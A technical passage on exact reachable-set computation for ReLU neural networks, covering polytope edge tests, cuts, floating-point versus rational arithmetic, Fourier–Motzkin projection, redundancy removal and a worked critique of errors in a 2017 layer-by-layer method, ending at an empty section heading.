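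There, most programs use one of the two edge tests of the double description method. Each test uses the inequalities that are tight (hold with equality) at both vertices. The rank test accepts the pair as an edge if d − 1 of these inequalities have linearly independent coefficient vectors, so that they define the line through the two vertices. The combinatorial test accepts the pair if there is no third vertex at which all these inequalities are tight.

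Merely counting the shared inequalities can give the wrong answer if the polytope is not simple. In five dimensions, place one square in the first two coordinates and another in the next two, with the second at height 1 in the fifth coordinate. Their convex hull has eight vertices and eight facets. Opposite corners of the first square lie on four common facets, which is d − 1, but the segment between them is a diagonal of the square, not an edge. The four inequalities have rank 3, so the rank test rejects the pair. The combinatorial test also rejects it, because the first square's other two corners lie on the same four facets.

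*Attempting the impossible* (Csirmaz and Csirmaz, 2024) compares the running times of the two tests. The rank test takes about d²w operations for w shared inequalities in d dimensions, regardless of the number of vertices. It is sensitive to rounding, and exact arithmetic can make it very slow. The combinatorial test compares bit strings, which rounding does not affect, but its running time grows with the number of vertices. With four shared inequalities in five dimensions, the rank test takes about 100 operations, so it suits ACAS Xu pieces with many vertices. *Optimizing the double description method for normal surface enumeration* (2008) reports that Fukuda and Prodon nevertheless had better results with the combinatorial test, which often stops early. For programs that test all pairs, *Complementary vertices and adjacency testing in polytopes* (Burton, 2012) gives a precomputation that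 makes each later test faster. If the polytope is not simple, Burton's test may leave some pairs undecided.

Both the rank test and the combinatorial test require the inequalities as well as the vertices. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, use only the vertices. If two vertices u and v share an edge, their midpoint can be written as a weighted average of the listed vertices in only one way, with weight 1/2 on each of u and v. The pair therefore fails the test if the midpoint is also a weighted average in which u or v has weight zero. For instance, the diamond's vertices (0,1) and (0,−3) have the midpoint (0,−1), which is also the midpoint of (2,−1) and (−2,−1), so (0,1) and (0,−3) do not share an edge.

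Zago et al. formulate this test with one binary variable, but two ordinary LPs, each with one of the two weights set to zero, give the same answer. A box with 32 vertices has 496 vertex pairs, so testing them brings back the LPs that the sign check had avoided.

### Updating the edges after every cut

In the running example, the cut z₁ = 0 passes through the diamond's vertices (0,1) and (0,−3), so it adds no vertices. It splits the diamond into two triangles, whose third corners are (2,−1) and (−2,−1). The segment from (0,1) to (0,−3) was a diagonal of the diamond and becomes a new edge, shared by both triangles. The new inequality is tight at both endpoints of the segment, and the midpoint can no longer be written as a convex combination of (2,−1) and (−2,−1), because each triangle contains only one of them.

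The cut z₂ = 0 then meets this new edge. In the right-hand triangle, z₂ is 1 at (0,1), −1 at (2,−1) and −3 at (0,−3), so two edges cross the hyperplane:

- from (0,1) to (2,−1), t = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and p = (1,0);
- from (0,1) to (0,−3), t = 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 and p = (0,0).

The upper part is the triangle with vertices (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the lower part has the vertices (0,0), (1,0), (2,−1) and (0,−3).

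A program that kept using the diamond's four original edges would find (1,0) and (−1,0) but miss (0,0). For the pattern (1,1), it would store the segment from (0,1) to (1,0) instead of the triangle. The computed set would then lack the output (0.4,0.4), which the layer produces from the input (0.9,−0.5). If that output were unsafe, the verifier could wrongly report the network as safe.

A program must therefore update the edges after every cut. Changing the order of the cuts does not help, because cutting along z₂ = 0 first creates an edge from (−1,0) to (1,0), which z₁ = 0 then meets at (0,0). *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024) explains that, in general, adjacency depends on all the other vertices, so a cut that removes some of them can make a new pair adjacent. Zago and colleagues nevertheless find the edges only once per layer, before applying any of its hyperplanes.

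In higher dimensions, a new edge appears wherever the hyperplane cuts a two-dimensional face. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) uses this to update the edges without testing all pairs of vertices. Berzins assumes that no vertex lies on the hyperplane. Each two-dimensional face that is cut then has exactly two edges that cross the hyperplane, and the new edge joins their crossing points. For example, the plane x₁ = 0 crosses four edges of the cube [−1,1]³ and cuts four of its faces, which gives four new vertices and four new edges. Berzins's program lists the faces around each crossing edge and pairs the crossing edges that share a face. The assumption that no vertex lies on the hyperplane fails at the first cut of the running example, where both ends of the new edge are existing vertices.

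Berzins's program also avoids duplicate work by storing every edge once and splitting it once. Away from the border of the input set, an edge in d dimensions belongs to 2^(d−1) neighbouring pieces, or 16 in five dimensions, and a program that handles each piece separately computes the same crossing point once for each of them. However, Berzins's program has to keep the vertices and edges of all the pieces in memory together.

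### One neuron at a time

Xiang and colleagues write a layer's output as a union over all 2ⁿ activation patterns of its n neurons. For a layer of 50 neurons, testing each pattern separately would mean checking about 10¹⁵ systems of inequalities. Sotoudeh and Thakur criticise this approach.

Cutting along one neuron's hyperplane at a time rules out impossible activation patterns early. If the tenth neuron's hyperplane in a 50-neuron layer misses a piece, one crossing test rules out all 2⁴⁰ patterns (about a trillion) that combine this piece with the sign the tenth neuron never takes on it. The number of pieces never decreases, because both parts of a crossed polytope are non-empty. A layer of n neurons that starts with one polytope and ends with k pieces therefore takes at most nk crossing tests.

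The number of pieces also grows more slowly than 2ⁿ once a single layer has more neurons (n) than the input has dimensions (d). Liu and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the number of neurons in a layer, but n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions. For 50 neurons and five inputs, the bound is 2,369,936 regions, so the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network needs at most about 118 million crossing tests.

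The analysis can process a layer's neurons in any order, but it is faster to start with those that are active on the whole polytope. Such a neuron needs one test before the polytope is cut, but k tests after the polytope has been cut into k pieces.

The order in which a program processes the pieces also affects its performance. Bak and colleagues compared breadth-first search, which advances all pieces together, with depth-first search, which follows one piece to the output before returning to the others. With a limit of ten minutes per instance, breadth-first search settled about 90 of 180 ACAS Xu instances and depth-first search about 120. Most of the gain came from unsafe instances, where depth-first search often found a violation quickly. A program that computes the complete reachable set must visit every piece in either order, so the main benefit of depth-first search in that case is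 lower memory use.

### Rounding near the hyperplane

In floating-point arithmetic, a program can get the sign of h wrong when the true value is close to zero. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 evaluates to about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ in double precision, so a vertex at (0.1, 0.2) that should lie on the hyperplane x₁ + x₂ = 0.3 counts as positive.

Exact coincidences are rare. Gaines and Bi, following earlier work, assume that at most d of the network's bent hyperplanes meet at any point of a d-dimensional input space, an assumption that fails only for a measure-zero set of weights. But near coincidences have positive probability, and a reachable set with thousands of pieces has many places where they can occur.

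Suppose that rounding shifts the diamond to the right by δ = 10⁻¹⁵. The cut z₁ = 0 now crosses two edges, at (0,1−δ) and (0,−3+δ). The right-hand part has five corners instead of three, including two pairs of corners about 10⁻¹⁵ apart. Later cuts can split the tiny edge joining each pair, so the vertex list fills up with near-duplicates.

A common remedy is to treat values of h within a tolerance τ of zero as zero. This also removes slivers, pieces so thin that h stays close to zero on them. If h is at most τ on a sliver and the program treats the neuron as inactive there, it replaces an output between 0 and τ with 0. The resulting error in the network's output is at most τ times the product of the norms of the later weight matrices. To account for this, a verifier can add up these bounds over all the neurons where it used the tolerance and enlarge the unsafe set by the total.

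When a polytope is stored as inequalities, a program can split it whenever it is unclear whether the hyperplane crosses it. Every point satisfies h ≥ 0 or h ≤ 0, so the two parts always cover the polytope, and an unnecessary split only adds computation time. However, the LPs also have tolerances. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), nnenum, a verifier from Bak's group, solves its LPs with GLPK or, optionally, Gurobi. By default, Gurobi lets a solution violate an inequality by up to 10⁻⁶, so a computed minimum of −10⁻⁷ for h is weak evidence that the hyperplane crosses the polytope.

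Sotoudeh and Thakur prefer vertices partly for numerical reasons. An error in a vertex only misplaces that vertex slightly, while an error in the direction of a boundary hyperplane shifts the boundary by an amount that grows with distance along it. This shift is limited for a bounded piece, but a tiny error can still move the intersection of two nearly parallel boundaries a long way.

The edge-crossing formula is more robust. Because h(u) and h(v) have opposite signs, the subtraction in its denominator adds their magnitudes, and no digits cancel. If the edge is almost parallel to the hyperplane, rounding can move p along the edge, but p stays close to the edge and h(p) stays close to zero. In a network with four layers of ten neurons, Berzins found that neurons meant to be exactly zero at the computed vertices were off by at most about a ten-millionth of the width of the input box. He notes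 that this check does not measure how far the vertices are from their true positions.

One disadvantage of using vertices is that rounding can leave part of the polytope uncovered. If rounding places p slightly inside the polytope, the two parts don't cover the thin triangle between u, p and v. A proof of safety would have to account for this gap.

### Rational arithmetic and the meaning of "exact"

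Rational arithmetic removes the rounding errors. Every floating-point weight is a fraction, so a program can compute each h, t and p exactly, but the fractions become long. The input of a neuron in the sixth hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network depends on the network's inputs through products of six weights, which take about 318 bits if each weight has 53 significant bits. A vertex in five dimensions is the solution of five such equations, and its numerators and denominators can reach about 1,600 bits, or 25 times the length of a double-precision number. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest either using rationals throughout or computing in floating point and then confirming the result with multiple-precision numbers.

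Most developers use floating point but still call their methods exact, because the algorithm does not approximate any neuron and would return precisely the reachable set in real arithmetic. Its errors come only from rounding and are usually far smaller than those of an approximate method. In the running example, the convex hull of the reachable set contains (1,0.5), which is about 0.35 from the nearest reachable output, whereas rounding errors in a layer of this size are around 10⁻¹⁵.

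Exact reachability analysis done in floating point does not prove that a network is safe, because an unsafe output can lie closer to the computed set than the rounding error. Rational arithmetic removes this error for the network as a mathematical function. But the network on board an aircraft also computes in floating point, so its outputs can fall slightly outside even a perfectly computed reachable set.

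## Affine maps, projection and the removal of redundant data

After the cuts, a layer sets the inactive coordinates of each piece to zero, and the next layer applies its weights and biases. A program that stores vertices applies both steps to each vertex. A program that stores inequalities has to rewrite each inequality in the new coordinates, which is easy if the two steps keep different points of the piece distinct. If they lower the piece's dimension, the program has to eliminate variables, which can produce far more inequalities than the new piece needs.

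### Mapping a piece into the next layer

In the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, W has 50 rows and 5 columns, so computing Wv + b for the 32 corners v of the input box takes 8,000 multiplications. If the map never sends two points to the same place, every vertex remains a vertex. Otherwise, some vertices can merge or end up between others. In the running example, the piece with pattern (1,0) has vertices (0,0), (1,0), (2,−1) and (0,−3). Setting z₂ to zero maps them to (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (0,0), and only (0,0) and (2,0) are vertices of the resulting segment.

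For a piece Ax ≤ c, the program has to express x in terms of z = Wx + b. If W is square and invertible, then x = W⁻¹(z − b), and the inequalities become

AW⁻¹z ≤ c + AW⁻¹b.

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) uses this formula to map pieces of the input space to the output. In the running example, x₁ = (z₁ + z₂ + 1)/2, so the row x₁ ≤ 1 becomes z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, which is the first row of the diamond. The map leaves the number of rows unchanged, and redundant rows stay redundant. Wetzlinger and colleagues report that CORA applied an invertible matrix to random polytopes in 50 dimensions in 0.001 seconds. The inverse W⁻¹, which isn't needed to map vertices, amplifies rounding errors when W is nearly singular.

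### Equality rows for flat pieces

Most layers have more neurons than the network has inputs. Suppose the example layer also contains the neuron z₃ = x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 from the previous section. The image of the square is then a flat parallelogram in three-dimensional space. Its H-representation consists of the diamond's four rows and the equation

z₁ − 3z₂ + 2z₃ = 11,

which fixes z₃ once z₁ and z₂ are known. A program that accepts only inequalities has to write the equation as two opposite rows.

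The same construction works for any number of neurons. The program picks d neurons with linearly independent weight vectors, where d is the number of inputs. The pre-activations of these neurons determine x, so the formula above gives the inequalities. Each remaining neuron adds one equation. A five-dimensional box mapped into a 50-neuron layer therefore has 10 inequalities and 45 equations, or 100 inequalities if the program has to write each equation as two inequalities.

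Equations also make it easier to set coordinates to zero. If the second of the three neurons is inactive, the program solves the equation for z₂, substitutes the result, z₂ = (z₁ + 2z₃ − 11)/3, into the other rows and records y₂ = 0. The substitution does not increase the number of rows. *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections* (Avis and Jordan, 2024) uses substitution first whenever an equation contains the variable to eliminate.

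Substitution is enough when the map preserves the piece's dimension. If a piece of dimension d has an image of dimension r, the program must eliminate d − r variables by a more computationally intensive method. In the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, a five-dimensional piece keeps all its dimensions if five neurons with independent weights are active. If only three neurons are active, the image has at most three dimensions, so at least two variables need the more intensive method. The output layer maps 50 coordinates to 5, but a five-dimensional piece comes with 45 equations, and substituting them leaves a 5 × 5 matrix. If that matrix is invertible, the formula for invertible maps applies.

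Programs don't always use this structure. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool of the same name, lists computationally intensive affine maps and frequent conversions between the two representations as the main limits of its polyhedron method.

### Fourier–Motzkin elimination

The two-neuron running example has no equation to substitute. For the pattern (1,0), Xiang and colleagues stack the diamond's rows with one sign row per neuron:

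- z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, −z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3, z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3 and −z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 from the diamond;
- −z₁ ≤ 0 because the first neuron is active;
- z₂ ≤ 0 because the second neuron is inactive.

The output is (z₁, 0), so the program needs the range of z₁ over all points that satisfy these six rows. Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which Fourier discovered in 1824 and Motzkin rediscovered in 1936, removes z₂ as follows:

1. Solve each row that contains z₂ for z₂. A positive coefficient gives an upper bound and a negative coefficient gives a lower bound.
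2. For every pair of a lower bound L and an upper bound U, write the new row L ≤ U.
3. Copy the rows that do not contain z₂, and discard the others.

A suitable z₂ exists exactly when the largest lower bound is at most the smallest upper bound, which is the case when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. The new rows therefore describe the projection exactly. With p upper bounds and q lower bounds, the step produces pq new rows. Here p = 3 and q = 2:

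| Lower bound on z₂ | with z₂ ≤ 1 − z₁ | with z₂ ≤ 1 + z₁ | with z₂ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ ≥ −3 − z₁ | 0 ≤ 4 | z₁ ≥ −2 | z₁ ≥ −3 |
| z₂ ≥ z₁ − 3 | z₁ ≤ 2 | 0 ≤ 4 | z₁ ≤ 3 |

With the copied row z₁ ≥ 0, this makes seven rows. Two are trivial and three others are redundant, which leaves 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2. Adding y₂ = 0 gives the segment from (0,0) to (2,0), the same result as mapping the vertices.

### How repeated elimination grows

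A Fourier–Motzkin step that starts with m rows produces at most m²/4 rows (for m ≥ 4), reached when half of the rows are upper bounds and half are lower bounds. If the program keeps every row, this growth can repeat at each step. *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination* (Khanna, 2026) gives a bound of 4(m/4)^(2ᵏ) rows after k steps. Starting from 20 rows in five dimensions, the bound is 100 after one step, 2,500 after two, 1,562,500 after three and about 6 × 10¹¹ after four. After the fourth step only one variable remains, and the projection is an interval that needs two rows.

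The number of rows needed to describe the projection grows much more slowly. By Farkas' lemma, every valid inequality for the projection is a non-negative combination of the original rows in which the eliminated variables cancel. Khanna shows that combinations of at most k + 1 original rows are enough after k eliminations. For 20 rows and three eliminations, a full-dimensional projection therefore needs at most 6,195 rows, the number of sets of at most four original rows. Almost all the rows the elimination could produce are therefore redundant, and a practical program removes them after each step.

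Imbert's test finds some of them cheaply. It records which original rows contributed to each new row and, in its simplest form, deletes any row that descends from more than k + 1 of them. However, Khanna shows that combining this test with ordinary redundancy removal can delete rows that the projection needs. In his example, the first elimination gives three non-trivial rows:

- y + w ≤ 0;
- 2y + z − w ≤ 0;
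- −y − z + 2w ≤ 0.

The first constraint, y + w ≤ 0, is the sum of the other two, so an LP test deletes it. Eliminating z then adds the remaining two and produces y + w ≤ 0 again, but this copy is derived from four original rows after only two eliminations, so Imbert's test deletes it too and no constraint is left. In a verifier, this mistake could cause false alarms. Khanna's remedy is to reset the records after every LP pass.

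The order of elimination also has a large effect. Khanna eliminated 12 of 15 variables from six random polytopes with 44 to 56 rows, removing redundant rows by LP after each step. The results had only 5 to 14 rows, but with a fixed order the slowest run took more than 15 hours. On his large instances, choosing the variable that produces the fewest new rows was slower than a random order. He did better by trying every remaining variable at each step, removing the redundant rows in each case and keeping the system with the fewest rows. This made the six runs 6 to 25 times as fast as the fixed order, although it used several processor cores instead of one.

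CORA also projects by Fourier–Motzkin elimination. To compute a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one polytope and a point from another, it eliminates d variables from a system of inequalities in 2d variables. Wetzlinger and colleagues report an average time of 0.097 seconds for d = 4 and at least 10 seconds for d = 10.

### The hardness of projection

Avoiding the intermediate systems does not remove the difficulty. Tiwary (2008), in *Complexity of Computing the Projection of Polytopes*, classifies the problem by what the program starts with and what it has to produce. As with vertex enumeration, he measures running time against the combined size of input and output:

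| Given | Vertices of the projection | Inequalities of the projection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertices | Polynomial | As hard as vertex enumeration | As hard as vertex enumeration |
| Inequalities | NP-hard | NP-hard | As hard as vertex enumeration |
| Both | Polynomial | As hard as vertex enumeration | As hard as vertex enumeration |

Tiwary's hardness proof starts from a polytope P given by inequalities and a polytope Q given by points v₁, …, vₖ. Deciding whether some part of P lies outside Q is NP-complete. The intersection of P and Q consists of the points x that satisfy P's inequalities and have the form x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Projecting out the weights from this short system in x and λ gives the inequalities of the intersection, which match those of P exactly when P lies inside Q. An efficient projection algorithm would therefore decide containment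 efficiently.

The result applies to reachability. If a single layer copies some of its inputs, ignores the rest and has biases large enough to keep every neuron active, its reachable set is a shifted projection of the input set. Computing the inequalities of an exact reachable set is therefore NP-hard for general input polytopes, even for one layer with no cuts.

Producing both descriptions is easier than producing one because a longer output allows more running time. Tiwary's method for producing both keeps a list of known vertices of the projection and enumerates the facets of their convex hull. For each facet, an LP over the original polytope checks whether any point projects beyond it. If one does, the LP finds a new vertex. Otherwise, the facet is final. In the running example, two LPs over the six rows give the minimum 0 and the maximum 2 of z₁, without creating any of the seven rows.

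Tiwary also gives an efficient algorithm for computing the inequalities when the projection directions are non-degenerate, meaning that none is parallel to a proper face of the polytope. Random directions satisfy this condition with probability 1, but ReLU layers usually violate it. For example, setting z₂ to zero moves points parallel to the hyperplane z₁ = 0, which contains an edge of the piece with pattern (1,0), from (0,0) to (0,−3). The same happens whenever another neuron's activation hyperplane contributes a facet.

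The NP-hardness results apply when the dimension can grow without limit. In a fixed dimension, such as the five inputs of ACAS Xu, a program can enumerate the vertices, project them and convert the result back to halfspaces in polynomial time.

### The detour through vertices

Avis and Jordan tested this detour on a six-dimensional polytope with 3,551 inequalities. Eliminating one variable produced 3,134,438 inequalities, close to the maximum of 3,152,400, although 17,947 are enough to describe the projection. Removing the redundant ones took more than eight days, even with Clarkson's method, which the next subsection explains.

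The polytope has 303,965 vertices, and lrslib found them in about a minute. Dropping a coordinate from each one took almost no time. Converting the result back to inequalities in five dimensions took about 32 hours on 160 cores and did not finish within a week on a single core. Projecting through the vertices becomes faster as the target dimension falls, because the projected polytope becomes simpler. On one core, converting back took less than 17 hours in four dimensions and about two minutes in two. Fourier–Motzkin elimination becomes slower as the target dimension falls, because each further variable requires another step.

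The better route therefore depends on how many dimensions a ReLU layer removes. If a piece collapses from five dimensions to one or two, the detour avoids several rounds of elimination and ends with an easy conversion. If the piece has thousands of rows but loses only one dimension, either route can be slow.

### Finding redundant rows and points

To test the inequality aᵢ·x ≤ cᵢ, a program leaves it out and solves

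maximise aᵢ·x subject to aⱼ·x ≤ cⱼ for every j ≠ i.

The row is redundant exactly when the maximum is at most cᵢ. For the row z₁ ≤ 3 in the example, the maximum of z₁ over the other rows is 2, so the program can delete it. If the LP has no finite maximum, the row is not redundant. Khanna warns that some solvers report such an LP as infeasible, so the program has to check the solver's status as well as the value. Adding the relaxed constraint aᵢ·x ≤ cᵢ + 1 avoids the problem.

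To test the point vₖ, the program asks whether the other points can reproduce it. Zago and colleagues write this as the LP

find weights λᵢ ≥ 0 with λₖ = 0, Σλᵢ = 1 and Σλᵢvᵢ = vₖ.

If such weights exist, vₖ is redundant. For the point (1,0) on the segment, the weights are 1/2 on (0,0) and 1/2 on (2,0). For vertex lists, CORA uses Quickhull instead of these LPs, and Quickhull also computes all the facets. Wetzlinger and colleagues found that removing redundant vertices this way took 0.793 seconds in 10 dimensions and at least 10 seconds in 20, while removing redundant inequalities took CORA only 0.049 seconds in 20 dimensions.

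The tests must run one after another, with each redundant item deleted before the next test. Otherwise a program could delete two rows that are redundant only because of each other. For example, the list for the segment from (0,0) to (2,0) might contain both y₁ ≤ 2 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. Each is redundant while the other is present, but deleting both would remove the bound at the segment's right-hand end.

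Avis and Jordan faced this problem when they ran the tests in parallel. Their program first solves one LP that maximises the smallest slack over all the inequalities. If the maximum is zero, some inequalities always hold with equality, and the program must find them. It then uses all the equations to eliminate variables, which leaves a full-dimensional system where rows with the same effect are multiples of each other. After scaling the rows and deleting duplicates, it can test the rest independently. Avis and Jordan prove that Fourier–Motzkin elimination creates no new hidden equalities if the starting system has none. A cut through the interior of a piece creates none either, because both parts keep the piece's dimension. A reachability program that records its equations therefore need not search for them again after each layer.

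### Clarkson's method and cheaper tests

The basic method solves m LPs, each with up to m − 1 rows. Kenneth Clarkson's method of 1994 also solves m LPs, but each contains only rows that the program already knows to be necessary, plus the row under test. To test a row, the program

1. maximises the row's left-hand side subject to the known necessary rows;
2. deletes the row if the maximum is within its bound;
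3. otherwise takes a point that violates the row and follows the straight line to it from a point strictly inside the polytope;
4. adds the first row whose boundary this line meets to the necessary rows, and tests the original row again if it was a different one.

The right half of the diamond illustrates the steps. Suppose the program has marked z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and −z₁ ≤ 0 as necessary and now tests −z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3. The two marked rows do not bound z₂ from below, so the LP can return a violating point such as (0.5, −4.5). The line from the interior point (0.5, −1) to this point first meets z₁ − z₂ = 3, at (0.5, −2.5), so the program adds z₁ − z₂ ≤ 3 to the necessary rows. When it repeats the test, the maximum of −z₁ − z₂ is 3, so it deletes the tested row.

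If s of the m rows are necessary, every LP has at most about s rows. Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák's *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection* (2014) describes this as a major improvement when s is much smaller than m. The method requires a full-dimensional polytope and an interior point, so a flat piece needs its equations substituted first. Ties also need care because the line may meet several boundaries at the same point, and one of the corresponding rows may be redundant.

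Avis and Jordan compared both methods on one core, using exact arithmetic:

| Input | Needed | Basic method | Clarkson's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 inequalities in 6 dimensions | 261 | 2,814 s | 83 s |
| 40,000 inequalities in 6 dimensions | 3,551 | 8,515 s | 729 s |
| 9,075 points in 35 dimensions | 36 | 9,518 s | 194 s |
| 20,001 points in 3 dimensions | 20,000 | 4,833 s | 1,899 s |
| 3,447 inequalities in 21 dimensions | 3,444 | 203 s | 165 s |

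The two methods ran in different libraries, so some of the difference may come from the implementations. But the gap is largest when most input rows are redundant, as expected in theory. Most of the rows describing a piece of a ReLU network tend to be redundant, as Gaines and Bi's bound on the average number of facets suggests. For an ACAS Xu piece with 10 necessary rows, Clarkson's method solves LPs with about 10 rows instead of hundreds.

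Many rows do not need an LP of their own. Vincent and Schwager first compute the smallest box around the piece, which takes two LPs per dimension. The interval formula in the previous section then gives the maximum of aᵢ·x over this box. If that maximum is at most cᵢ, the row is redundant. In their experiments, this test found about 90% of the redundant rows. For an ACAS Xu piece, 10 LPs for the box could replace more than 200 others.

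In another shortcut, when an LP shows that a row is redundant, CORA marks all other rows that are tight at the optimal vertex as necessary. At a degenerate vertex, this can mark a redundant row as necessary. Suppose the right half of the diamond also has the row z₂ ≤ 1. The LP for this row has its optimum at (0,1), where the redundant row −z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 is also tight, so CORA keeps that second row. The stored polytope is still correct but has one more row than it needs.

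*Redundancies in Linear Systems with two Variables per Inequality* (Fukuda and Szedlák, 2016) gives a faster algorithm for systems with at most two variables per row. The example layer has this form, but a densely connected layer with five inputs does not.

### Skipping the removal through many layers

Leaving redundant inequalities in place affects only the running time. As long as substitution suffices, each neuron adds only one row, so the LPs for an ACAS Xu piece never exceed 310 rows. Removing redundant rows after each layer keeps all the LPs small but requires solving additional LPs, about 60 per layer if 10 rows survive each time. For larger networks, the removal itself can become slow. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports very heavy computation when thousands of inequalities must be tested in sequence.

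The number of rows grows much faster when pieces lose dimensions. If a piece has 60 rows after the first hidden layer and loses two dimensions there, Fourier–Motzkin elimination can produce 900 rows in the first step and 202,500 in the second. If only 10 of the 60 rows are necessary and the program removes the others first, the limits are 25 and 156. A program should therefore remove redundant rows both before and after a projection.

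A vertex list needs cleaning only after a map that merges points or removes dimensions, because other affine maps preserve vertices. Skipping it there can produce wrong results. Suppose a program keeps the list (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (0,0) for the segment in the running example, and the next layer has a neuron with input y₁ − 1.5. This neuron is positive only at (2,0), so the program has to find the edge that crosses y₁ = 1.5. The midpoint test of Zago and colleagues, which assumes that all the points are vertices, finds no edges in this list:

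- the midpoint of (0,0) and (2,0) is (1,0), which is itself in the list;
- the midpoint of (0,0) and (1,0) is also a weighted average of (0,0) and (2,0), and so is the midpoint of (1,0) and (2,0);
- the midpoint of the two copies of (0,0) is either copy alone.

The active part would then be the single point (2,0) instead of the segment from (1.5,0) to (2,0). As with a missed edge, the verifier could wrongly report the network as safe.

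Joining each of the p positive points to each of the q negative points would avoid this error but add pq points. Fourier–Motzkin elimination has the same growth because polarity turns combining two rows into combining two points.

### Emptiness, safety checks and the cost of each operation

A program that tries activation patterns one by one has to check whether each resulting system has a solution. With inequalities, each check takes one LP. CORA looks for non-negative multipliers that combine the rows into a contradiction, like the certificate in the first section. A polytope given by vertices is empty only if its vertex list is empty.

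A common safety requirement on the output y is g·y ≤ γ, which describes a halfspace. Checking it takes one LP per piece if the pieces are stored as inequalities, or one dot product per vertex if they are stored as vertex lists. A program that keeps each piece in input coordinates can run the LP there and avoid the projection.

The table gives the computational complexity for one piece with m inequalities or v vertices in d dimensions. Here s is the number of necessary inequalities and n is the number of neurons in the next layer.

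| Operation | Inequalities | Vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing test | Up to 2 LPs | About vd operations |
| Cut | One extra row for each part | Up to v²/4 edge tests if the edges are unknown, then about d operations per new vertex |
| Affine map, W invertible | One matrix inverse and about md² operations | About vd² operations |
| Affine map to n > d dimensions, no dimension lost | The same for d of the neurons, plus n − d equations | About vnd operations |
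| Projection along one coordinate | Substitution if an equation contains it; otherwise up to m²/4 rows. NP-hard for many coordinates | Delete or zero one entry per vertex |
| Redundancy removal | m LPs, with about s rows each in Clarkson's method | v LPs with up to v − 1 weights each |
| Emptiness | 1 LP | Check whether the list is empty |
| Containment in a safe halfspace | 1 LP | About vd operations |

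## The first layer-by-layer method on inequalities: Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017

The most direct way to compute an exact reachable set is to write one system of inequalities for each activation pattern of a layer and discard those with no solution. Xiang and colleagues proposed this method in December 2017, and Liu and colleagues call it ExactReach in their survey. Each layer maps a union of polytopes in H-representation to another such union.

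### One system of inequalities per pattern

Xiang and colleagues number the activation patterns of a layer with n neurons from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 and use the binary digits of each number h as the pattern's bits. The matrix P_h has these bits on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, like the mask D in the first section. For the running example, P₀ = diag(0,0), P₁ = diag(0,1), P₂ = diag(1,0) and P₃ = diag(1,1).

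The derivation distinguishes three cases:

- All neurons are active, and the layer outputs Wx + b unchanged.
- All neurons are inactive, and the layer outputs the zero vector.
- Some neurons are active and others are not, which covers the remaining 2ⁿ − 2 patterns.

For each input polytope Ax ≤ c and each pattern h, the algorithm

1. adds the rows (I − P_h)(Wx + b) ≤ 0 for the inactive neurons and −P_h(Wx + b) ≤ 0 for the active ones;
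2. checks whether the combined system has a solution, and drops the pattern if it has none;
3. computes the layer's output on the remaining polytope and adds it to the union.

For the pattern (1,0) in the running example, step 1 adds x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 to the square's four rows. It also adds two rows of the form 0 ≤ 0, because each neuron has a row in both blocks but a condition in only one. Liu and colleagues avoid these empty rows by writing the conditions as (I − 2P_h)(Wx + b) ≤ 0, where the diagonal of I − 2P_h has 1 for each inactive neuron and −1 for each active one.

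An output layer without ReLUs needs only step 3. The safety check then takes one LP per output polytope.

### The projection missing from the theorem

For mixed patterns, the derivation in the 2017 paper correctly gives the output of a ReLU applied directly to a vector x as y = P_h x, where the matrix P_h sets the inactive coordinates to zero. It then adds the condition P_h x ≥ 0 for the active neurons, but writes the resulting output set with y = x, omitting P_h. The theorems and pseudocode repeat the omission, so they give a full layer's output on a mixed pattern as Wx + b instead of P_h(Wx + b).

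In the running example, the printed set for the pattern (1,0) is the piece of the diamond before the projection, a quadrilateral with vertices (0,0), (1,0), (2,−1) and (0,−3). It contains (1,−1), which no ReLU layer can output because ReLU outputs are never negative. The layer's actual output for the corresponding input, (0.5,0.5), is (1,0).

The printed union also omits some of the layer's outputs. All of its pieces lie in the diamond, where z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, so the part of the spike between (1,0) and (2,0) is missing. The formula is therefore unsound, because a verifier that followed it would confirm that y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 1.5, although the input (1,1) produces (2,0). It is also incomplete, because the verifier would report a violation of y₂ ≥ 0 that cannot happen.

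Without P_h, the layer would lose almost all of its nonlinearity. The union of its pieces would be the affine image of the input polytope, except that the all-inactive piece would map to the origin.

The corrected output set is

Y_h = {P_h(Wx + b) : Ax ≤ c, (I − P_h)(Wx + b) ≤ 0, −P_h(Wx + b) ≤ 0}.

This covers all three cases, since P_h is the identity matrix when all neurons are active and zero when none are. The paper's main conclusion, that a layer's output is a finite union of polytopes, still holds. The paper's figure for a two-dimensional example correctly shows the outputs of the two mixed patterns as line segments on the coordinate axes.

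However, the corrected method takes more computation. In the printed theorem for a bare ReLU, each output polytope keeps its old rows and gains some sign conditions. With P_h restored, the program has to eliminate coordinates, for instance by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, or convert the piece to vertices.

The theorem for full layers also contains a sign error. Its bound for active neurons is −P_h b, but the proof and the pseudocode correctly have P_h b. For the pattern (0,1) in the running example, this error turns the condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 into x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1. The second neuron would then count as active at (−0.5,0), even though its input there is −1.5.

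### The seven-layer experiment

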